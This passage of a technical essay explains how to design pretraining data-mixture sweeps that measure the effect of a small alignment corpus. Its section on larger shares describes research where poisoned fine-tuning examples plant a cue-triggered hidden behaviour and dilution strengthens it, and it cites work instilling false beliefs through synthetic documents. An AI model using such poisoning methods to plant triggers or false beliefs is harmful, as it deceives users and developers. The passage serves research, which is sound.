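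However, a principle such as accepting shutdown is probably harder to learn than a birth date or a maximum, because the model has to recognize when the principle applies. The capacity argument also covers only what lowers training loss. A model can predict alignment documents better by learning their vocabulary and format, which recur in nearly every document. So held-out loss could start to fall at a very low share while the model's behavior stays the same.

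Two fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing for a threshold. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents supporting one false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The model typically began to treat the claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more documents. The result resembles a threshold, but the four corpus sizes are too far apart to show whether belief rose suddenly or steadily.

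*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on documents claiming that most people use AI assistants to exploit others. These documents made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100% of a fixed number of training tokens. At 1%, the models endorsed this claim 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. So a corpus can have a large effect at a 1% share when every document in it repeats the same message.

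Behavior followed a different curve from endorsement. Kumar and colleagues also made a version of the corpus with descriptions of AI behavior removed. At a 1% share, both the original and the filtered version produced 64% endorsement. But in a game where the model decides how much of $10 to entrust to a stranger, it sent an average of $4.38 after training on the original and $5.41 after training on the filtered version.

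Both experiments started from finished models, which had already learned to read and reason about such documents. In pretraining, a model has to learn those abilities from the same mixture that contains the documents. No published study appears to have varied the share of an alignment corpus in pretraining finely enough to find a threshold or rule one out, so the claim that repeated messages lower the threshold is still an untested inference.

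Even if each message has a threshold, a sweep may not show a clear jump. Gu and colleagues expect blurrier transitions in mixed corpora such as Wikipedia, where simple facts and difficult theories have different thresholds. The same should hold for an alignment corpus that covers honesty, shutdown and a dozen other topics. The average score could rise smoothly while the model learns nothing about the rarer topics, which separate scores for each topic would show.

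The remedies must also be adapted somewhat. Removing half of the biographies removes half of the facts, whereas removing a random half of an alignment corpus leaves the same messages at the same frequency. To make each message more common at a fixed share, the developer would have to drop whole topics, which may be unacceptable for a corpus meant to influence behavior broadly.

Short restatements are easier to add because stating a principle takes far fewer tokens than illustrating it with a story. But Slocum and colleagues found that realistic documents instilled a claim better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens. They also found that more varied documents hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved how well the model applied the claim elsewhere. Short restatements might therefore help a model recite a principle more than they help it act on one.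 Gu and colleagues kept the full documents and added short entries alongside them, which seems safer.

### When a larger share has less effect

All of this assumes that a larger share has at least as much effect as a smaller one, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples, which were meant to instill a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain cue. The poisoned examples often had little effect on their own, but diluting them with clean examples of the same kind, without the cue, made the hidden behavior much stronger.

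With the total number of examples fixed, the effect was close to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked in between. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples provide the contrast needed to show whether the behavior goes with the cue or the task, which is unclear when every example contains both. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and extreme dilution weakened it.

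The experiments used small models and did not cover pretraining, so they don't show that an alignment corpus would behave this way. They do show that the rest of the mixture can determine what a model learns from a corpus. In the midtraining sweep by O'Brien and colleagues, which also used documents that tied bad behavior to a cue, harmful advice fell and then rose again as the dose grew. An exponential or an offset power law can't reproduce a fall followed by a rise. A developer who tests only the planned share and a much larger one could underestimate the corpus's effect.

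## How the choice of trial mixtures distorts predictions near zero

Even a formula with the right shape can predict poorly if the trial runs use the wrong shares of each source. Many developers draw the mixtures for their sweeps at random, which works well for large sources. But when a corpus makes up only 0.1% of the data, random draws either leave it out of almost every run or give all the runs nearly the same mixture.

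### Drawing mixtures at random

The standard random generator of mixtures is the Dirichlet distribution, which has two settings. The centre gives each source's average share, and the concentration controls how tightly the draws cluster around it. If a source's average share is *a* and the concentration is *γ*, the variance of its share is

*a*(1 − *a*)/(*γ* + 1)

One or two sources usually take up most of a mixture when the concentration is low, whereas every mixture is close to the centre when it is high.

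Liu and colleagues centred their draws on the natural shares (each source's fraction of the available tokens) and used concentrations from 0.1 to 5. They wanted shares ranging from 0 to 100%, but without much weight on sources with less than 1% of the tokens, because training a large model would use up the text from those sources. Limiting the weight of rare sources makes sense in a search for the best mixture of 17 sources, but it removes most of the runs that could show what a rare source does.

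Suppose a small corpus has an average share of 0.1%. At a concentration of 1, the probability that its share falls below a small value *x* is about *x*^0.001. Its share is therefore below one part in a million in 98.6% of draws. In a 1-billion-token proxy run, one part in a million is 1,000 tokens, or about one document. Only 0.46% of draws fall between 0.01% and 1%, the range that matters for this corpus. A sweep of 512 runs, the number Liu and colleagues used, would have about two runs in that range on average, and one such sweep in ten would have none.

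The table gives the expected number of runs out of 512 at three concentrations. The last row shows how much a large source varies in the same sweep.

| Share of the small corpus | Concentration 1 | Concentration 100 | Concentration 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001% | 505 | 214 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01% | 2 | 125 | 48 |
| 0.01 to 1% | 2 | 161 | 463 |
| Above 1% | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of a source with a 50% share | 35 points | 5 points | 1.6 points |

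A sweep at a concentration of 1 therefore has about 505 runs with effectively none of the corpus, and almost no other runs to compare them with. The corpus's average share stays at 0.1% only because roughly one draw in 400 gives it more than 10% of the mixture. Even at a concentration of 5, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues used, only about 11 runs would have a share between 0.01% and 1%.

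A concentration of 1,000 puts nine runs out of ten in the right range. But the source with a 50% share then stays between about 47% and 53% in nearly every run, so the sweep hardly tests the effect of large sources. Measuring that source's effect as precisely as at a concentration of 1 would take about 500 times as many runs. A concentration of 100 is a compromise that isn't especially good for getting runs into the right range or for measuring the large sources.

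Developers can also move the centre, often by flattening the natural shares with a temperature *T*. As Chen and colleagues define it in their survey of data mixing, this means raising each share to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 2 turns natural shares of 50, 49.9 and 0.1% into about 49, 49 and 2.2%. At a concentration of 1, this increases the number of runs in which the small corpus has a share between 0.01% and 1% from two to about 44, but the corpus would still be practically absent from three-quarters of the sweep.

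A badly chosen centre can harm the fit for the large sources. In their Olmix experiments, Chen and colleagues compared three centres by the final model's loss on correct answers, in bits per byte. The natural shares gave 0.765, a mixture known to be good gave 0.763, and a deliberately bad mixture gave 0.797. Raising one source from 0.1% to 2% is a much smaller change than centring the sweep on a bad mixture, so it should do little harm.

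### Dense and sparse sweeps

Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of handling shares near zero. For a dense sweep, they discarded any mixture in which a source had a share of zero. For a sparse sweep, they set every share below 5% to zero and scaled up the remaining shares to sum to one. They used each kind of sweep to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model.

The sparse sweep worked better for 24 topics of web text, while the dense sweep worked better for seven sources such as code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Chen and colleagues recommend sparse sweeps for topics and dense sweeps for sources. They suspect that the best topic mixtures leave out some topics entirely, such as adult content. But someone had chosen each of the seven sources because they judged it useful.

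The 5% rule makes a sparse sweep unsuitable for a small corpus, because the corpus can only appear at 5% or more, 50 times its planned share of 0.1%. At a concentration of 1, each run has a 0.3% chance of including the corpus, so a sweep of 128 runs, the size that Chen and colleagues used for topics, has a 68% chance of never including it. If that happens, the data can't determine the corpus's coefficient, and the fitted value comes from the fitting program's starting values or from a penalty on large coefficients. At a concentration of 1,000, the corpus would practically never reach 5%.

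The rule can also remove ordinary sources, such as fashion and beauty, which makes up less than 0.8% of the web text that Chen and colleagues divided into topics. This matters less when the goal is to find which topics deserve a large share, because the runs that include a topic can still reveal a benefit at shares of 5% or more.

A dense sweep avoids the cut-off but guarantees only that every share is above zero, and a share of one in a billion would meet that condition. A developer who uses either design should leave the small corpus out of the random draw and set its share separately. Chen and colleagues have published the data from their sweeps, so developers can check which shares the runs covered before copying the design.

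### Why clustered draws inflate the error

Random draws have a measurable cost even for large sources. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, worked out the error for the simplest case, in which performance is a weighted sum of the shares, with one coefficient per source. The best sweep for estimating these coefficients trains each proxy on a single source and gives every source the same number of runs. With *d* sources, *m* runs and a noise variance of *σ*² per run, the total squared error of the coefficients is then

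*σ*²*d*²/*m*

Their theorem shows that Dirichlet draws multiply this error by a factor of order 1/*c*, where *c* is the average of 1/(1 + *γ*) over the concentrations *γ* in the sweep. If every draw uses the same concentration, 1/*c* rises from 2 at a concentration of 1 to 1,001 at a concentration of 1,000. At the higher concentration, the mixtures cluster so closely around the centre that the runs contain little information about any source.

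Very unequal shares increase the error. Suppose that, after flattening, the *k*th largest source has a share proportional to 1/*k*^*p*. If *p* is greater than 1, the error grows by another factor of order *d*^(*p* − 1), because the smallest sources appear too rarely for the sweep to measure them. With *d* = 100 sources and *p* = 1.5, this factor is about 10.

Baniecki and colleagues found that this second problem was negligible in their experiments, where *p* was below 0.5. But an alignment corpus is much rarer than their sources. If the natural shares of their 24 topics continued along the same curve, a 25th topic would have about 2% of the text, which is 20 times the share of a corpus that makes up 0.1% of it.

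The variance of a source's estimated slope is the noise variance divided by the number of runs and by the variance of the source's share. It is 250 times as large for a source with an average share of 0.1% as for one with an average share of 50%. This ratio is the same at any concentration, but giving the small corpus a larger average share can remove the gap.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that a lower concentration always helps when effects are linear and nothing limits the shares. This advice could mislead a developer with a small corpus. At a concentration of 1, about 99% of the variance in the corpus's share comes from the rare draws above 10%. Those few runs determine the slope, which is informative about a share of 0.1% only if the effect remains linear down to that share.

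### The 288-source experiment

In practice, developers limit each source's share because they can repeat a source only a limited number of times when training a large model. Baniecki and colleagues capped each source at a fixed multiple of its natural share and rejected draws that exceeded any cap. Low concentrations produce lopsided mixtures, which usually exceed at least one cap. With many sources, only high concentrations produce enough acceptable draws, and those draws cluster.

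They tested this on about 200 billion tokens of web text, divided by topic and format into 288 sources. At the usual concentrations, their sampler produced too few acceptable mixtures, so they searched for better settings and ended up with concentrations between 40 and 4,000. They trained 1,024 proxy models with 60 million parameters each on these mixtures, and another 1,024 on mixtures from their own method.

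Baniecki and colleagues tried to predict the results of the Dirichlet sweep with a linear model, boosted trees and an exponential law. None did well, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was at most 0.39. The mixtures were so similar that scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, varied only a fifth as much as in the other sweep. With only 24 sources, where low concentrations still worked, all three models fitted well under both methods.

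An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. When they excluded trial mixtures that would repeat a source more than four times in the target run, the final model's loss was 0.786 bits per byte. When they allowed any trial mixture and applied the limit only to the final choice, the loss was 0.765.

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily lead to a bad mixture, though. Baniecki and colleagues fitted a linear model to the 288-source Dirichlet sweep and trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on the mixture it selected. The language model scored 59.7% on HellaSwag, compared with 61.5% for their own sampling method and about 55% for boosted trees and the exponential law, both fitted to Dirichlet draws. In this case, the choice of formula mattered more than the choice of trial mixtures. They trained each language model only once, so a gap of two points could be partly chance.

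### Putting each source at its cap or at zero

Baniecki and colleagues replace random shares with a simpler scheme. They put the sources in random order and give each in turn its maximum share until the total reaches 100%. Every source is then either at its maximum or absent, except the last one added, which gets what is left. They also use each order in reverse, so the sources missing from one run come first in the next.

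A corpus with a natural share of 0.1% and a cap of four times that has a share of 0.4% in some runs and zero in the rest. With many sources, it appears in about a quarter of the runs, or 128 out of 512. Its share varies 1.7 times as much as at a concentration of 1,000, so estimating a linear effect to the same precision takes only a third as many runs. The shares of the large sources also vary much more. For mixtures with equal caps, Baniecki and colleagues prove that no other design has a lower error on average if the effects are linear.

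Measurements at only two shares can't show whether the gain rises in a straight line between them. The corpus's share would fall between zero and its cap only when it is the last source added, which would happen in about one run in a thousand. A developer who needs the gain at 0.1% therefore has to assume that it is a quarter of the gain at 0.4%.

On the invented smooth curve from the section on formulas, the gain at 0.4% is 0.148 nats. A straight line through the points at zero and 0.4% predicts a gain of 0.037 nats at 0.1%, where the true gain is 0.067, and 0.371 nats at 1%, where the true gain is 0.213. A sweep that tests only those two mixtures would also miss the invented threshold at 0.5%, because both are below it.

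Baniecki and colleagues allow for diminishing returns when they choose the final mixture. They can replace each share in the calculation with its square root or logarithm, so that extra text from a source counts for less and less. This raised HellaSwag accuracy from 54.3% to as much as 56.8% with 24 sources, but slightly lowered it with 288. But they treat the amount of curvature as a setting rather than estimating it from the sweep.

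That setting can decide whether a small corpus is included at all, so two developers could make opposite decisions from the same sweep. With straight lines, the method fills the best sources to their caps and may leave nothing for a corpus that is good but not among the best. With any curvature, it gives some share to every source with a better-than-average coefficient, because the assumed curve is infinitely steep at zero.

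The scheme also produces odd mixtures when there are only a few large sources. Suppose the corpus is mixed with two sources that each have a natural share of about 50%. Four times 50% is more than the whole mixture, so whichever large source comes first fills all the remaining space. Every run then consists almost entirely of one large source, and the sweep measures the corpus's effect only in mixtures that nobody plans to use.

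### Too few runs near the planned share

A sweep with few informative runs gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a formula accounts for the large sources but still leaves an error of about 0.03 nats in each run's loss on the corpus, the typical error of the exponential fits described earlier. The two useful runs from a 512-run sweep at a concentration of 1 would then give the average gain at shares near 0.1% with a standard error of about 0.021 nats. If the true gain is 0.01 nats, the developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the corpus makes the loss worse.

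Reducing the standard error to 0.0025 nats, a quarter of that gain, takes 144 useful runs. To produce that many by chance, the sweep would need about 31,000 runs at a concentration of 1 and about 160 at a concentration of 1,000.

If each source is either absent or at its cap, 512 runs would measure the gain at 0.4% to within about 0.003 nats. More runs can reduce this error, and a developer can detect it by repeating the sweep with new draws and seeing how much the estimates vary.

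### Large shares determine the curve

The next distortion would remain even if training had no noise. In an example using the same invented smooth curve, a sweep of 512 runs has 508 zero-dose runs and one run each at 0.1, 10, 30 and 50%. The run at 0.1% measures the true gain there, 0.067 nats.

If the developer fits an exponential only to the zero-dose runs and the three runs at large shares, the curve predicts a gain of 0.0076 nats at a 0.1% share. Adding the run at 0.1% raises the prediction to 0.0078 nats. The curve still misses the gain measured in that run by a factor of more than eight, even though the measurement is perfect.

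The least-squares fit misses the run at 0.1% by 0.059 nats because an exponential has only one rate constant. A rate high enough to match that run would make the curve level off well before 10%, which would increase the errors at all three large shares. The 0.059-nat error is easy to overlook across a whole sweep because it raises the average squared error by less than 0.00001.

A straight-line fit responds even less to results at small doses. If the sweep has 510 zero-dose runs, one run at 0.1% and one at 30%, the line predicts a gain of 0.0014 nats at 0.1%. That prediction would change by only about 0.02% of its value if the run at 0.1% had shown no gain. Repeating the sweep would produce the same error.

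Before trusting such a fit, a developer can plot its errors separately for the runs where the small corpus makes up less than 1% of the mixture. If the measured losses in those runs are nearly all on the same side of the curve, the runs with large shares have probably given the curve the wrong shape.

### The corpus always replaces something

The measured effect of a corpus also depends on which text it replaces, because raising one share lowers others. Suppose, as an illustration, that replacing one percentage point of web text with the corpus lowers the loss on the corpus by 0.02 nats, and that replacing one point of web text with code raises it by 0.01. The same dose then has a different effect in each case:

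| What the corpus replaces | Fall in loss per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Web text | 0.020 nats |
| Code | 0.030 nats |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.025 nats |
| The average of all three sources, including the corpus | 0.017 nats |

The last row follows Baniecki and colleagues in shifting the coefficients so that they average zero. Each coefficient then measures a source relative to the unweighted average of all sources. With 288 sources, that average could differ greatly from the text that the corpus would replace in a real run.

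In an exponential law, only the differences between the sources' coefficients are meaningful. Chen and colleagues point out that the multiplier in front of the exponential is redundant, because adding the same number to every coefficient has the same effect as changing the multiplier. A negative coefficient for the corpus therefore doesn't show that the corpus lowers the loss. To find that out, the developer has to subtract the coefficients of the text the corpus would replace.

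Drawing mixtures at random makes the corpus's effect harder to estimate, because the shares of the large sources change at the same time. At a concentration of 1,000, the corpus's share typically varies by 0.1 percentage points, which changes the loss by about 0.0025 nats if the corpus replaces equal amounts of web text and code. The balance between web text and code varies by about 1.6 percentage points, which changes the loss by 0.016 nats, about six times as much.

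In principle, the fit can separate the two effects. But in a sweep of 30 runs, the corpus's share and the share of web text will usually be correlated by chance, at around 0.18 in either direction. If the formula left out the effect of web text, this correlation would shift the corpus's apparent effect by about 0.003 nats, which is more than the corpus's real effect. A formula that describes the large sources slightly wrongly would cause part of that error.

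Repeating the same 30 mixtures with new random seeds wouldn't remove the correlation, because it comes from the mixtures. The developer would have to draw new mixtures, or vary the corpus's share while keeping the proportions of the large sources fixed.

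## Designing a sweep for a rare source

A developer can avoid most of the problems of random mixtures by running two sweeps. The first sets the proportions of the large sources, and the second, which is much smaller, varies only the small corpus. The examples below reuse the earlier corpus of 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with a 2-billion-token proxy and a planned share of 0.1%.

### Settling the large sources first

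Standard sweeps work well for large sources, so a first sweep can set their proportions by the usual method, without the small corpus. A second sweep then varies the share of the small corpus and scales the large sources down by the same factor. If the first sweep gives 70% web text, 20% code and 10% books, adding the corpus at 1% changes these to 69.3%, 19.8% and 9.9%.

Chen and colleagues call this mixture reuse in their Olmix experiments, and use it to update a mixture when a developer adds or changes a source. They treat all the unchanged sources as one virtual source with fixed internal proportions, then run a new sweep over only the virtual source and the new or changed sources.

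Chen and colleagues tested mixture reuse on a sequence of five updates that began with 24 web topics and ended with 64 sources. The updates included adding code in 15 programming languages and dividing a set of scientific PDFs by topic. Recomputing the whole mixture after every update took 832 proxy runs and improved the average task performance of 1-billion-parameter models by 12.2% over mixing the sources in proportion to their size. Mixture reuse took 216 runs, 74% fewer, and improved performance by 11.6%, which is 95% of the full gain. Full recomputation with a similarly small number of runs improved performance by only 10.8%.

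They also worked out when reuse should be safe. Combining their two bounds gives

performance lost by reuse ≤ *C* × *κ*² × *w*

Here *w* is the total share of the new sources in the best new mixture, *κ* measures how strongly the new and old sources affect the same tasks, and *C* is a constant. If a developer has only enough alignment documents for a 0.1% share, *w* is at most 0.001. In the experiments, a stricter limit on repetition reduced the share that new sources could take, and the loss from reuse shrank as expected.

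The bound doesn't give a number, because *C* is unknown. It also assumes that the exponential law holds and that the old mixture was the best for the old sources. Still, a source at 0.1% is unlikely to change the best ratio of web text to code by much.

### When the corpus interacts with another source

Chen and colleagues call *κ* the coupling between sources. They found strong coupling when they added code to the web topics, because one of those topics was software development, which affects the same programming tasks. The best share of that topic changed a lot, while the best shares of the other topics hardly changed. Recomputing the share of software development along with the shares of the new code solved most of the problem. Across the five updates, this partial reuse took 272 runs and achieved 98% of the full gain. They don't offer an automatic way to find such pairs, so the developer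 has to guess which sources overlap.

The source most likely to interact with an alignment corpus is web text about AI, which made up far more of the training data than the synthetic corpus did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The same alignment documents could have a larger effect in a mixture with less of that text.

This is only a problem if the large sources change after the second sweep. If they stay fixed, the sweep measures the corpus's effect in the mixture that the target will use. If the team hasn't decided whether to filter out half of the AI text, it can test whether the decision matters with six more runs. Three would use the filtered mixture with no alignment documents, and three would use the filtered mixture with a 1% dose. The team can then compare the gain from the corpus in the filtered and unfiltered mixtures.

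A 1% dose is better for this test than the planned 0.1%, because the same proportional change is easier to detect in a larger gain. With the seed noise assumed later in this section, the test can detect a change of about 0.03 nats. On the invented smooth curve from the section on formulas, that is 15% of the gain at a 1% dose but half of the gain at 0.1%. If the gain clearly differs between the two mixtures, the developer needs a separate dose curve for each mixture still under consideration.

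### Deciding what the corpus replaces

Shrinking all the large sources in proportion is a sensible default, but a developer may plan to shrink only one of them. The table compares the two choices at a 3% dose.

| Source | No corpus | Corpus replaces all sources in proportion | Corpus replaces only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 70% | 67.9% | 70% |
| Code | 20% | 19.4% | 17% |
| Books | 10% | 9.7% | 10% |
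| Small corpus | 0% | 3% | 3% |

If the corpus replaces only code, the model trains on 15% less code, and its loss on code will probably rise. The developer might then blame the alignment documents for damage that any other text in their place would have caused.

The choice of which source to replace also changes the dose curve. In the earlier illustration, each percentage point of the corpus lowered the loss on that corpus by 0.01 nats more when it replaced code than when it replaced web text. The difference would be only 0.001 nats at a 0.1% dose, too small for an ordinary sweep to detect, but 0.03 nats at 3%, enough to bend the curve.

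The sweep should therefore replace the same text that the target run will replace. A developer can also add the documents to an unchanged training set, as Tice and colleagues did when they added 5 billion synthetic tokens to 500 billion tokens of web text. This makes the run 1% longer, and part of any improvement could come from the extra training, so the zero-dose run needs the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text, like the controls that Baines and colleagues trained.

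### Six doses on a logarithmic scale

A reasonable set of doses is 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3% of the training tokens. With three seeds at each dose, the sweep takes 18 runs.

The non-zero doses increase by a factor of about three at each step. Six evenly spaced doses from 0 to 3% would be 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3%, with no non-zero dose near the planned share of 0.1%. Logarithmic spacing suits a developer who doesn't know where the curve bends, because it gives the range from 0.03 to 0.3% as many runs as the range from 0.3 to 3%. It also locates a threshold to within a factor of about three. With the invented threshold at 0.5%, the models would show no gain at 0.3% and a large one at 1%. The developer could then add runs at 0.55% to narrow down the threshold.

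A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the zero-dose runs have to be added separately. Every estimate of the gain depends on them.

The doses above the planned share help determine the shape of the curve. Some are too high for the target run, where a 3% share of 5 trillion tokens would mean 300 passes over this corpus, but in the proxy 3% uses only 60,000 of the 500,000 documents. High doses also help because a small proxy that is below its threshold at 0.1% may be above it at 3%.

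It makes sense to train the six runs at 0 and 3% first. If the loss on the corpus is the same at both, the other 12 runs would almost certainly be wasted, and the developer should switch to a larger proxy. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of model architectures, gives a rough idea of the compute needed. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter took about 24 GPU-hours for a model with 110 million active parameters and 108 for one with 300 million. At those rates, 18 runs would take about 430 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 1,900 at the larger one.

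The Olmix rule requires three runs per source plus three more. Mixture reuse leaves only two sources, the virtual one and the small corpus, so the rule requires nine runs, half of the eighteen used here. But Olmix derived the rule by checking how many runs the exponential law needs to find a mixture with good average performance. Measuring the curve of one rare source is harder, and the developer also needs repeated runs to measure the noise.

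Another option is to add the corpus to the first sweep as a 25th source. By the same rule, this raises the total from 75 runs to 78, compared with 93 for two separate sweeps. But hardly any of the 78 runs would include enough of the corpus to be useful.

### Inserting an exact number of documents

Many training programs choose the source of each document at random, with probabilities equal to the mixture shares, so the number of documents from a rare source varies from run to run. If the expected number is 20, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 documents, which is 22% of the expected number.

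At 0.03%, the example proxy trains on 600 documents, and random sampling would make that number vary by only 4%. But if the documents cover 30 topics, each topic has just 20, and that number would vary by 22%. On the invented curve, a 22% error in a dose of 0.1% changes the loss by 0.01 nats, as much as the seed noise assumed below. The developer can remove this error by fixing the number of documents for each topic in advance.

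*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used such a design to study how particular training samples affect a model's internal mechanisms. The researchers inserted exactly 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples, either all at once after step 900 or evenly between steps 900 and 1,400. They tested each combination with natural samples they expected to matter, synthetic samples and randomly chosen samples, for a total of 25 runs including a baseline. The random samples control for the disturbance that any insertion causes.

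To keep a source's share constant throughout training, the developer should spread its documents over the whole run. The developer can divide the run into as many equal stretches as there are documents and put one document at a random position in each. It's also worth counting the corpus tokens the model actually trains on, since some programs cut documents off at the end of a sequence.

The random choice of documents also adds noise. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), average benchmark scores varied across random choices of training documents with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 percentage points, about as much as they varied across training seeds. Each of the three seeds should therefore use a different random ordering of the corpus, so that the variation between seeds includes the effect of document choice. The lowest dose takes the first 600 documents in that ordering,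 the next takes the first 2,000, and so on. Within a seed, each dose then contains all the documents in the smaller doses, so a lucky draw can't make a small dose look better than a large one.

All these runs use each document at most once. If the target run will repeat the corpus, the results need the correction for repeated passes described earlier.

### Measuring more than the corpus's own loss

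The main measurement is loss on held-out documents from the corpus. It is sensitive to small doses and takes little compute, but it can fall when the model has learned only the documents' format and vocabulary.

The held-out documents should come from prompts or scenarios that the developer excluded from training. If a language model wrote 50 versions of each scenario and the developer holds out a random 1% of documents, the training data will contain other versions of nearly every held-out document's scenario.

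A second measurement is the loss on related text outside the corpus, such as human-written essays about how AI systems should behave. If the loss on held-out corpus documents falls by 0.07 nats at the planned dose but the loss on the essays doesn't change, the model has probably learned the style of the corpus. If both fall, it has learned something that carries over to other writing.

The developer also needs to measure the loss on each large source, to see how much adding the corpus raises it. The developer should test every model on the same documents, so that an unusually hard set affects all doses equally.

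### The smallest detectable gain

Suppose that runs with the same mixture but different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The mean of three runs then has a standard error of 0.01/√3, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of

0.01 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.008 nats

The table applies this to the invented smooth curve. The gains are illustrations, not findings.

| Share | Documents in the proxy run | Gain over zero dose (nats) | Gain in standard errors |
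|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 600 | 0.026 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.067 | 8 |
| 0.3% | 6,000 | 0.129 | 16 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.213 | 26 |
| 3% | 60,000 | 0.290 | 36 |

The gain at the planned share of 0.1% is unmistakable. The gain at 0.03% is about three standard errors, so it is very probably real, but its size is uncertain by about 60% in either direction.

A less favorable curve would be much harder to measure. The exponential fitted earlier to shares of 0, 10 and 50% predicts a gain of 0.007 nats at 0.1%, less than one standard error. If that were the true curve, the developer could not detect the gain at the planned share and would have to infer it from the runs at 1 and 3%.

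To plan the number of seeds, the developer can use the standard formula for comparing two means:

seeds per dose ≈ 15.7 × (seed noise / gain)²

If the seed noise is 0.01 nats, detecting a gain of 0.007 nats 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 32 seeds per dose. With three seeds per dose, the smallest gain that meets this standard is about 2.3 times the seed noise, or 0.023 nats.

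The formula assumes that the developer knows the seed noise. Estimating it from the six runs in one comparison raises the smallest detectable gain by about a third. If the noise is similar at every dose, estimating it from all 18 runs reduces that increase to about a tenth.

Because every comparison uses the same three zero-dose runs, an unusually high or low loss in one of them shifts all five gains in the same direction. Adding three zero-dose runs would bring the sweep to 21 runs and reduce the standard error of every gain from 0.008 to 0.007 nats. Adding three runs at any other dose would reduce the standard error of only that dose's gain.

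### Published figures for seed noise

Assuming seed noise of 0.01 nats is about right for web text in small models. *Slicing and Dicing* trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was 0.01 on web pages, 0.02 on Wikipedia and 0.06 on code.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar noise for a 124-million-parameter model. The training loss of two runs differed by 0.011 on average when only the initialization changed and by 0.016 when only the order of the data changed. Those gaps correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.010 and 0.014. Training loss depends partly on which documents the model is training on at the time, so held-out loss may vary less.

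The noise is much smaller in large runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of low-precision training methods, trained two NVIDIA models three times each on a trillion tokens. Validation loss differed by at most 0.064% between runs of the same model, or about 0.001 nats at a loss of 2.

A developer with a small corpus should give more weight to the worrying figure for code than to the reassuring one for web text, because seed noise clearly depends on the kind of text and nobody seems to have published it for alignment documents. The table shows what a developer could detect with three seeds at each noise level, again using the invented curve.

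| Seed noise | Smallest detectable gain | Smallest dose in the sweep with a detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats, as for web text | 0.023 nats | 0.03% |
| 0.02 nats, as for Wikipedia | 0.046 nats | 0.1% |
| 0.06 nats, as for code | 0.137 nats | 1% |

With noise of 0.06 nats, the planned sweep could not measure the effect of a 0.1% share. The three zero-dose runs give a first estimate of the noise, so the developer can check its level before training the rest. But an estimate from three runs is rough and could easily be half the true value.

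Using the same three seeds at every dose may reduce the noise without adding runs. Runs with the same initialization and the same order of ordinary text share some of their random variation, which cancels when the developer subtracts one run's loss from the other's. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compared runs this way with three seeds per setting, at sizes from 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and ruled out improvements larger than 0.002 to 0.005 nats.

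Pairing helps less on some measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first stage of training on artificial data improves a model. On a grammar test, the baseline scores varied by 1.6 points across three seeds, and the paired difference still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. When planning the number of runs, the developer shouldn't assume that pairing will remove most of the noise.

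Training runs occasionally fail. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Two of the runs, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusual accuracy. If 4% of runs fail like this, a sweep of 18 has about an even chance of including a failed run. With three seeds per dose, a single failure can create a false effect or hide a real one. The developer should decide beforehand which signs of failure justify a rerun, and check for them in the loss on the large sources before seeing the results for the small corpus.

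### Behavior needs more seeds

Behavioral scores are usually noisier relative to the effects that matter. If the seed noise is 3 percentage points and the developer wants to detect a change of 5 points, the formula gives 5.7, so each dose needs about six seeds. With three seeds per dose, the developer would detect such a change only about half the time.

Published figures suggest that a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds is realistic, at least for small models. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a 151-million-parameter Turkish model trained with one recipe and three seeds got helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2, a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Another recipe had deflection rates of 4.2, 8.8 and 9.1%, a standard deviation of 2.7 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning seeds was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question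 benchmark. If both figures are 95% ranges, the standard deviation between seeds is about 3.5 points.

But some tests are far noisier. Three runs of the same recipe failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 questions about the Turkish model's identity (6, 18 and 36%). The standard deviation is 15 points, so detecting a 5-point change would take about 140 seeds per dose. Adding questions would help only a little, because random variation in 50 answers explains less than half of this spread.

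A developer can often reduce the noise by changing the measure. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* and found that scoring the probability a model gave to the correct answer produced more reliable results than counting correct answers. For a question with an aligned and a misaligned option, the corresponding measure is the difference between their log-probabilities. This can show a shift toward the aligned option before the model's choice changes.

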